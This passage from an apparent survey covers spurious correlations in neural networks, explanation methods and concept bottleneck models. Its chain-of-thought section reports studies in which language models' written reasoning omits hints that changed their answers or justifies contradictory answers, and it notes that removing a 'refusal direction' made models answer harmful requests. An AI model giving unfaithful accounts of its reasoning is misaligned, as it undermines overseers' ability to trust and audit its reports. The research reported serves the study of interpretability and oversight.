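Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, tinted without regard to the animal. Nearly all the training images were bluish, and only about 20 of 18,000 were greenish. When every test image was greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images had been greenish. The researchers use the same geometry to argue that the difference between the blue and green channels had become a spurious cue. Their theorem covers only linear classifiers,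 so they are extending it informally when they apply it to ResNets.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent always stops after a finite time, which matters even when the geometry is harmless. Return to the simplest case, where shape always equals the label, and let p be the share of training examples with a matching background. With an exponential loss, which shrinks rapidly as the score on the correct side grows, the average loss is

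L = p·e^−(w + v) + (1 − p)·e^−(w − v)

If the weights start at zero and change continuously for a time t, the scores on the two kinds of example are

matched: w + v = ln(1 + 2pt)

mismatched: w − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The background weight v is half the difference between these scores. It rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never falls. The shape weight w keeps growing, so the background's relative influence, v/w, shrinks to zero, but very slowly. For p = 0.95, v/w is 0.37 at t = 100, 0.18 at t = 10,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000.

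At the start of training, every example has the same loss, so the majority dominates the updates and pushes v up. Once the classifier gets the examples right, the loss is tiny, so the weights barely change. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second cause a *statistical skew*.

The classifier in this example never gets a training case wrong. The leftover background weight causes errors only if the shift also makes the background stronger or the shape fainter. At t = 100, a mismatched background would have to be about 2.7 times as strong as in training to change the answer.

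To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers built a balanced dataset in which the same images appeared with both matched and mismatched cues. They then duplicated the matched examples until these outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it does not change the geometry. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the cue, on handwritten digits and on small photographs.

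By the same logic, duplicating the mismatched examples until the groups are the same size would correct a statistical skew but not a geometric one. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that failure has more than one cause even on easy tasks, and that it is unclear whether one remedy can address them all.

Networks can also learn rare cues. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of at least 50,000 images. With the strongest random-noise pattern, one to three marked images were enough to make networks associate it with that class. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs both weakened the association.

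### Simplicity bias

Shape is as simple to use as the background in the tasks above, but in photographs, recognising a bird's shape takes much more complex processing than recognising blue water. Training tends to produce simple functions, which is called *simplicity bias*.

This bias is often given as a reason why networks generalise at all. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews research on networks with yes-or-no inputs, which supports the bound

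P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, K̃(f) is an estimate of f's complexity, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore exponentially unlikely. This bias toward simple functions weakens in some networks with very large random starting weights, but engineers don't normally use such settings.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that the same bias can do harm. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. A cue that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a cue along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

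One study trained networks on artificial data with one simple cue and many complex ones, any of which was enough to predict the label. To find out which cues the networks used, it shuffled the cues' values between examples and checked whether performance changed. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the AUC to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them.

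Another test used pairs of images, one above the other, in which a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits. They could have learned to tell the vehicles apart, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicle pictures alone.

In the most surprising experiment, the simple cue was only 95% reliable and the complex ones were 100% reliable. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on test data. When that cue was removed, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. In the two-cue example, the background rule gives the best accuracy on the training distribution, but here the networks' accuracy was lower than it could have been even without a shift. A search over training settings didn't fix this.

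It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious cues are simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a "feature". The paper defines the term rigorously and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the networks used in practice.

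### Backgrounds unrelated to the label

All the causes so far involve a cue that helps predict the label. More recently, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn background features that don't help predict it, as a by-product of learning the useful ones.

Suppose every training photograph, of cows and horses alike, was taken in daylight. Daylight is no help in telling the animals apart. Most modern networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero unless their total input is positive, and training only adjusts a unit's incoming weights on examples that activate it. Suppose a unit comes to respond to a share α of the cow pictures and a share β of the horse pictures. If daylight has an average strength μ in both, the push on the unit's daylight weight is roughly proportional to

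μ(α − β)

A linear unit has no cut-off, so every picture contributes, the cow and horse terms cancel, and the weight on daylight doesn't grow. A ReLU unit that has specialised in cows has α near 1 and β near 0, so nothing cancels the cow term and the unit learns to respond to daylight as well as cows. At night its total input drops, and it may switch off even when a cow is in plain view.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks, whose error becomes very small on the training distribution but stays large when the backgrounds shift. The proof assumes that the background features are independent of the label and that the useful features determine it, so an ordinary spurious correlation can't explain the failure. The evidence for deep networks is more indirect. For example, when the researchers added red borders to small photographs regardless of class, pictures of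 the features a ResNet had learned clearly changed colour.

In another experiment, which bears directly on concepts, they took networks that stay accurate under shift, such as CLIP, and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce their internal representations. On familiar data, simple classifiers using the copied representations did about as well as the originals. Under shift, they beat ordinary networks but closed only about half of the gap to the originals on the ImageNet-based tests. They did worse on wildlife photographs and on images in different styles.

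Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, because any in the original networks' representations should affect the originals and the copies similarly. They attribute the gap to feature contamination, but underspecification might also explain part of it. The copies learned to match the originals only on the training images, and many functions can agree on those images but differ on others.

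### What these causes mean for concepts

A concept layer could prevent the label predictor from putting any weight on the background itself, however skewed the data, by passing on only concepts that describe the animal. In the two-cue example, this would give 85% accuracy under all three conditions, which is ten points lower on the training distribution than when the network also uses the background.

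Good concepts might also help without blocking any cues. Suppose the network had two independent shape cues, each 85% reliable. Their combined weight would be 3.47, more than the background's 2.94, so the rule that scores best in training would follow them whenever they agreed. That rule would score 96.5% in training and 85% with random backgrounds. With the link reversed, it would score 73.5% instead of 5%. Real concepts are rarely this independent. For example, a blurred photograph can hide both the beak and the feet.

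Neither benefit requires the variables to have human names. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, couldn't have learned the position rule for stars and moons. Wen and colleagues steer a network toward the main object while still letting it see the background. One part of their system, PrimeNet, guesses the label from a crop of the object, and another part receives this guess along with the full image. The guess gives the network an easier cue than the background, much as the extra number did in their curve experiment. They report better results than several competing methods on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds and in simulated driving. Someone still has to specify that the foreground matters, but doesn't have to label parts such as beaks or feet. Other remedies that don't use explicit concepts include retraining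 only the network's last layer on balanced data.

Blocking the background at the last step also leaves the model free to use it earlier, when it predicts the concepts from pixels. The concept predictor is usually a network trained in the same way. If most waterbirds in the training photographs have webbed feet and 95% of them appear on water, then water is a good cue for "webbed feet" as well. Feet are small and often hidden, while water is easy to recognise, so simplicity bias would favour the same mistake. The label predictor would then receive a "webbed feet" prediction based on the background, which is one of several ways concept predictors can fail.

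Concept labels are most useful here if they vary among animals that share a background. If some waterbirds have black wings and others white, the network can't predict wing colour from the water and has to use the bird itself. Such labels rule out some of the models that would otherwise fit the data equally well. A concept that only restates the difference between waterbirds and landbirds helps much less.

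Even detailed labels may not make a network robust. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy CLIP, giving them a target for every number in its representation, which is far more guidance than a list of bird parts. The networks matched CLIP well on familiar images but still lost much of its robustness on unfamiliar ones.

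## Why is it hard for an end-to-end network to explain itself?

When a network misclassifies a gull in a forest, its users want to know which cue it relied on. An end-to-end network has no internal variable called "background" to inspect, so researchers have looked for explanations elsewhere. They use "explanation" to mean three different things. The first is a map of the pixels that mattered most, which software computes after the decision. The second is a language model's written account of its own reasoning. The third is a structure built into the model, such as a layer of concepts, through which every decision has to pass.

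A *faithful explanation* states what produced the output, while a plausible one need only give reasons that a reader would accept. If a network recognised a gull by the water behind it, "long, pointed wings" would be a plausible explanation but not a faithful one.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

The simplest kind of map uses a gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, given the image x, then *gradient saliency* is

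E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient of a network's score with respect to an image gives one number per pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which describes the whole model. For a deep network, the gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes around one image, and maps of these numbers tend to look noisy.

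Researchers have developed many variants. *Integrated Gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. *Guided Backpropagation* works back through the network, setting negative values to zero. *GradCAM* uses the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

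Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Random weights scrambled the signs of the values in the Integrated Gradients maps, but an outline of the bird was still visible. A map that traces the bird is therefore weak evidence that the network used the bird.

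Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight test has problems too. Maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to a lake, a faithful map should ignore the lake both before and after randomisation. Guided Backpropagation also beat plain gradients in their occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures the effect on the output. The weight test can expose a map that ignores the network entirely, but it is a poor way to rank other maps.

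A map that correctly shows which inputs a model uses can still mislead people about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus electrical hum, and another records only the hum. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so the second sensor gets a large weight and shows up on the map, even though it has no statistical link to the label. If the label is a disease, a doctor who took the map as evidence that the hum is related to the disease would be wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs *suppressor variables* and lists many popular methods that assign them importance, including Integrated Gradients.

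Maps also show where an important feature is, but not what it is. *Signal or noise?*, which tested networks that read electrocardiograms, points out that a highlighted T-wave could mean the network used the wave's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends with it. Accurate networks trained on the same data from different random starts gave maps with an average correlation of only 0.52. Underspecification may be part of the reason, since equally accurate networks can rely on different cues.

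### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Engineers most need an explanation when they don't already know what is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imitated that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in training data. In one task, a network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and all the images in one age group carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers then added the same signal to images from other groups. If this moved more than 85% of predictions to the marked group, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. In their normal networks, every signal moved fewer than 10% of predictions. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog breeds.

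For a network that relies on the tag, an ideal map highlights only the tag. The researchers scored real maps by their similarity to this ideal, with 1 meaning identical. On the bone-age task, gradient maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag, but they still scored 0.56 on the same images for normal networks, which ignored it. On dog breeds, the gradient maps resembled the ideal slightly more when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

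All the maps performed poorly on background blur. The study also tested concept activation vectors, which measure how strongly a class score depends on a property the engineer names. This method detected the tag and the stripes when the engineer tested for them, but missed the blur. When "tag" wasn't among the concepts tested, the scores for the other concepts did not distinguish the faulty network from the normal one.

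In a user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. With no explanations, the median rating for a network that relied on a spurious signal was 4. It fell to 3 with saliency maps, concept scores or a ranking of influential training images. When the researchers warned people about possible spurious signals, the median stayed at 3 with saliency maps and influential images. It fell to 2, a rejection, only with concept scores, which can test for a signal the user names.

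*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure for comparing how well any kind of explanation method detects unknown shortcuts. It reached the more positive conclusion that some methods may work.

### An impossibility theorem

Better maps may not solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that assign a number φⱼ to each input feature j of a model f at a point x. Many of these compare x with a baseline distribution μ, such as the training data or a black image. The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. Completeness requires the numbers to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

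Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that divides credit among features using a formula from game theory.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output would change if feature j moved by up to δ from its current value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

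- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest inside that range, combined with any piecewise linear function of two pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now take any two behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the attributions alone. The theorem states that

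specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would achieve the same trade-off.

When a model has one feature and the baseline is a single point b, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(b). If a loan model gives a score of 0.6 at both the applicant's income and the baseline income, income gets an attribution of zero. The score might be flat between the two incomes, or it might dip and then climb steeply just where the applicant is. The attribution is the same in both cases, although in the second a small raise would increase the score a lot. Linearity extends this construction to one feature among many.

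This worst-case result shows that the method must fail on some models, but not whether training tends to produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, provably give the right answer for small enough changes. They sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images.

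One suggested way to explain a prediction is to change a feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. With photographs, it is hard to choose what to change, because people aren't interested in the effect of a single pixel. A concept layer would let them change a concept such as wing colour instead.

### Written explanations

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The usual training does little to make this reasoning faithful to the computation behind the answer. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, including people's explanations of how they reached their own conclusions. Later training rewards answers that raters prefer or that a checker marks correct. Raters see the text but not the computation behind it, so they can reward a convincing false account as much as a true one. Rewarding only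 correct answers may even reduce faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that this kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

The written reasoning could still be faithful if the model needs it to work out the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short after each sentence and asking for an answer. If the answer is the same without the later sentences, the model had probably reached it before writing them. This doesn't prove the reasoning false, since a reason written afterwards can still be the real one.

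Other tests add a hint to the question and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as an opinion to agree with or information hidden in metadata. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer, the rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

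These percentages depend partly on the grader. Three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may also omit it because they are shorter.

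*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw the model's attention to option C, and the written argument for C might then actually determine the answer. The written argument would be incomplete but true.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked 15 leading models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the form of the question influenced the answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests.

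### Do models know anything about themselves?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what a faithful explanation should be good for, namely predicting what the model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the first model's explanation and once without. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

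NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

where Acc is the accuracy of the predictions. Across 7,000 question pairs, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

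To test whether a model's own explanations help prediction more than an outsider's guess would, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. This is evidence that models have some access to their own decision criteria, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

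More direct tests of introspection support the same conclusion. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than a different model trained on records of the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic (2025) recorded the internal activity that goes with a word, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word about 20% of the time with the best settings, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been added. This is too unreliable for an auditor to depend on, but it is hard to explain if models have no access to their internal states.

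### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity directly, but individual units rarely stand for one property each. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store more properties than the networks had units. When the properties rarely occurred together, the networks stored them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. The paper calls this *superposition*. With five properties and two units, the directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours.

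One can read a property from such a network by measuring how far the activations point in that property's direction. If only property 1 is present, the measurement is 1 for property 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.4 correctly picks out property 1. If properties 1 and 3 are both present, the measurement is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for property 2, which lies between them. The same threshold then misses both properties that are present and wrongly picks out property 2. This causes few errors in training if properties 1 and 3 almost never occur together there, but errors would become frequent if a shift made the pair common.

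*Sparse autoencoders* try to undo this overlap. An autoencoder of this kind takes a vector of activations a, converts it into a longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero, and reconstructs a from z:

z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Ideally, each entry of z then corresponds to one property that a person can name.

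Networks do develop readable structure without anyone imposing it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in each of 13 open chat models that controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

However, the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They cite a refusal feature that was found in chat-formatted data but failed to carry over to web text. An explanation based on such features may therefore fail under the same change in data that makes the model fail.

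Classifiers built on these features, known as probes, have not been more robust either. A Google DeepMind team (Smith and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests. Simple linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect on OOD requests. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features fitted the training data well but did clearly worse on OOD requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, with some tests under covariate shift, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoder features. Both studies tested patterns that autoencoders discovered, not concepts that people specified in advance.

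### Building the explanation into the model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wanted the explanation to be part of the calculation. Their networks have the form

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

where hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input and θᵢ(x) is the weight that concept gets for this input. If "webbed feet" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and "hooked beak" has 0.2 and −1, their contributions are 1.8 and −0.2 and the score is 1.6. The explanation lists these contributions, which add up to the score by construction.

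The form alone guarantees very little. A network could set every hᵢ to 1 and do all its work in the weights, which would make it an ordinary black box. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a stability condition. For every input x₀, there must be a constant L such that all inputs x close enough to x₀ satisfy

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The weights may differ between distant inputs, but nearby they can change only in proportion to the concepts. To encourage this, training penalises

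‖∇f(x) − Σᵢ θᵢ(x) ∇hᵢ(x)‖

By the product rule, the quantity inside the penalty equals Σᵢ hᵢ(x) ∇θᵢ(x), which is the part of the output's change that comes from changes in the weights. When the penalty is near zero, the model behaves locally like a linear model of its concepts, and each weight gives the effect of a small change in its concept on the output.

In the image experiments, the network discovered its own concepts. An autoencoder kept them informative, and a sparsity penalty kept most of them inactive for any one image. Users saw the training images that activated each concept most, but still had to guess what those images had in common. The functions h and θ are also deep networks, so the explanation doesn't cover how the model decided that a concept was present. Stability doesn't ensure that a concept means what its example images suggest, or that it carries no other information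 about the label.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against explaining black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. If an explanation matches on 90% of inputs, users can't tell whether the case in front of them is among the other 10%.

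Rudin also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least for data whose features are already meaningful. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use. She argued more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. If so, underspecification makes it easier to find an interpretable alternative.

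The argument is weaker for photographs, because individual pixels have no meaning. Rudin's group responded by building networks that compare parts of an image with stored patches from training images, so that a user can see which patches a prediction relied on. But Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that image compression, or noise too faint to see, could change which patches the network treated as similar. Users could see the patches behind a decision, but the network didn't measure similarity the way people assumed.

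Alex John London (2019), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that medicine often accepts treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they were justified because they had evidence that it helped. On this view, hospitals should ask for careful tests of accuracy instead of explanations. Distribution shift complicates the reply because a test at one hospital may not predict accuracy at the next. Knowing which cues a model uses would help hospitals anticipate such failures.

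Readable models don't always help their users, either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people models that predicted apartment prices. Participants who saw a simple, transparent model were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at judging when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail overwhelmed them.

Rudin also treats faithfulness as all or nothing, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed measuring it by degree. An explanation that corrects a third of wrong predictions, as in Mayne and colleagues' best cases, is useful for many purposes, but much less so for deciding whether a particular patient's diagnosis came from a hospital tag.

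## How is a network built around explicit concepts?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks discovered their own concepts, whereas in a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) people name them before training. A concept predictor g turns the input x into one number per concept, and a label predictor f turns those numbers into a label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The hats distinguish predictions from the true concepts c and label y. The label predictor never receives x itself. It is often a single linear layer, though some designs use logical rules or a causal graph.

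Koh and colleagues turned ordinary networks into CBMs by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. Systems from 2009 had already recognised faces and animals from predicted attributes, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Interest has since returned. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs, of which two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

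### One sparrow, from pixels to species

Most of this research relies on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found it in 72 of 123 papers. A single crowdworker labeled each photograph for 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise in these labels by majority vote within each species. If workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

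In the bird model, g is Inception-v3, a standard image network, with 112 outputs. The label predictor f has a weight for each pair of species and concept. For each species, it multiplies every concept's value by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then picks the species with the highest total.

Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, which looks much like a Le Conte's sparrow. With only four concepts and invented numbers, the calculation might be:

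| Concept | Predicted probability | Weight for Savannah | Weight for Le Conte's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| White throat | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm-coloured chest | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |

Savannah scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and Le Conte's scores 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the model gives the wrong answer. A user who sees in the photograph that the chest is striped can replace the 0.1 with 1, which raises Savannah's score to 3.8 and corrects the answer. This is called a *concept intervention*. It requires no retraining, but it leaves g unchanged, so the model may miss the stripes again in the next photograph.

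### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example needs an input, its concept labels and its final label. Let L_C be the loss on the concepts and L_Y the loss on the label. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- The *independent* scheme trains the parts separately. It fits g by minimising Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ), and fits f to the true concepts by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
- The *sequential* scheme trains g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
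- The *joint* scheme trains both parts at once by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)].

In the joint scheme, λ sets the weight of concept errors. The scheme approaches ordinary end-to-end training as λ nears zero, and the sequential scheme as λ grows very large.

The paper *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the schemes on CUB and on knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

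| Training | Wrong species (CUB) | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| End-to-end, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the joint scheme recovered most of the lost accuracy, since training on the label loss can adjust the concept scores to carry more information about the species. A score adjusted this way may no longer measure the concept it is named after.

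### Do corrections help?

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knows the true concepts. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several of these groups to get a large gain. The bird results are optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look the same.

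The training scheme affects how well corrections work. With no corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best once the expert had corrected every concept. Its label predictor had trained on true concepts. The label predictors in the other two models had trained on g's imperfect predictions, so corrected values were unfamiliar to them, a small distribution shift inside the model. For a joint X-ray model with a very low λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

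In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw scores with no upper limit, so no single number means "certainly striped". When intervening, the researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without interventions rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

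High accuracy doesn't guarantee that corrections will work, either. Replacing the X-ray model's small label network with a linear layer barely changed the model's accuracy but made corrections less effective. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

An intervention also changes only a number in the model. If swelling tends to accompany arthritis, setting "swelling" to zero may lower the predicted grade, but this isn't evidence that reducing a patient's swelling would treat the arthritis.

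### The cost and quality of hand labels

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that labelling each example for m concepts costs about m times as much as labelling it for one. Labelling CUB for its 312 attributes took about 3.7 million judgements. Labelling medical concepts requires experts, who cost more than crowdworkers.

Good concept labels can reduce the number of examples needed. On the X-rays, the sequential model matched the end-to-end one with about a quarter of the data, though CUB showed no such saving. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple linear case with d input values and k concepts. With many training examples, the independent model's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible model) divided by the standard model's is at most

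((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about 0.5. The result assumes that the label really does depend on the input through the concepts.

CUB's concept labels are noisy. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the majority-vote labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some disagreements occur because the attribute is out of view, others because males and females look different or because the crowdworker made a mistake.

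Every photograph of a species has the same majority-vote concept labels, so a network could get all the concepts right by identifying the species and outputting that species' labels. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained matched 95% of these labels. A network that reproduced what the annotators recorded for each photograph would match about 82%. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the beak or the wing in the image.

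### Concepts from networks that already exist

Knab and colleagues separate choosing the concepts from detecting them in the data. Hand labelling combines these two jobs, and later designs automate one or both.

A *post-hoc CBM* adds concept directions to an already trained network. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes several ways to find a direction. For the concept of stripes, one way is to average the network's internal features over images with stripes, do the same for images without them, and subtract one average from the other. Another is to fit a linear classifier, as for a concept activation vector. Each image's concept score measures how far its features point in that direction, and engineers train only a new label predictor on the scores.

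*Explain via Any Concept* (2024) notes that the example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to annotate the training set. On CUB, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) found that an ordinary CBM did slightly better than a post-hoc CBM but needed 112 annotations for every training image. A post-hoc CBM has the same weakness as concept activation vectors, since the original network may not have learned the concept.

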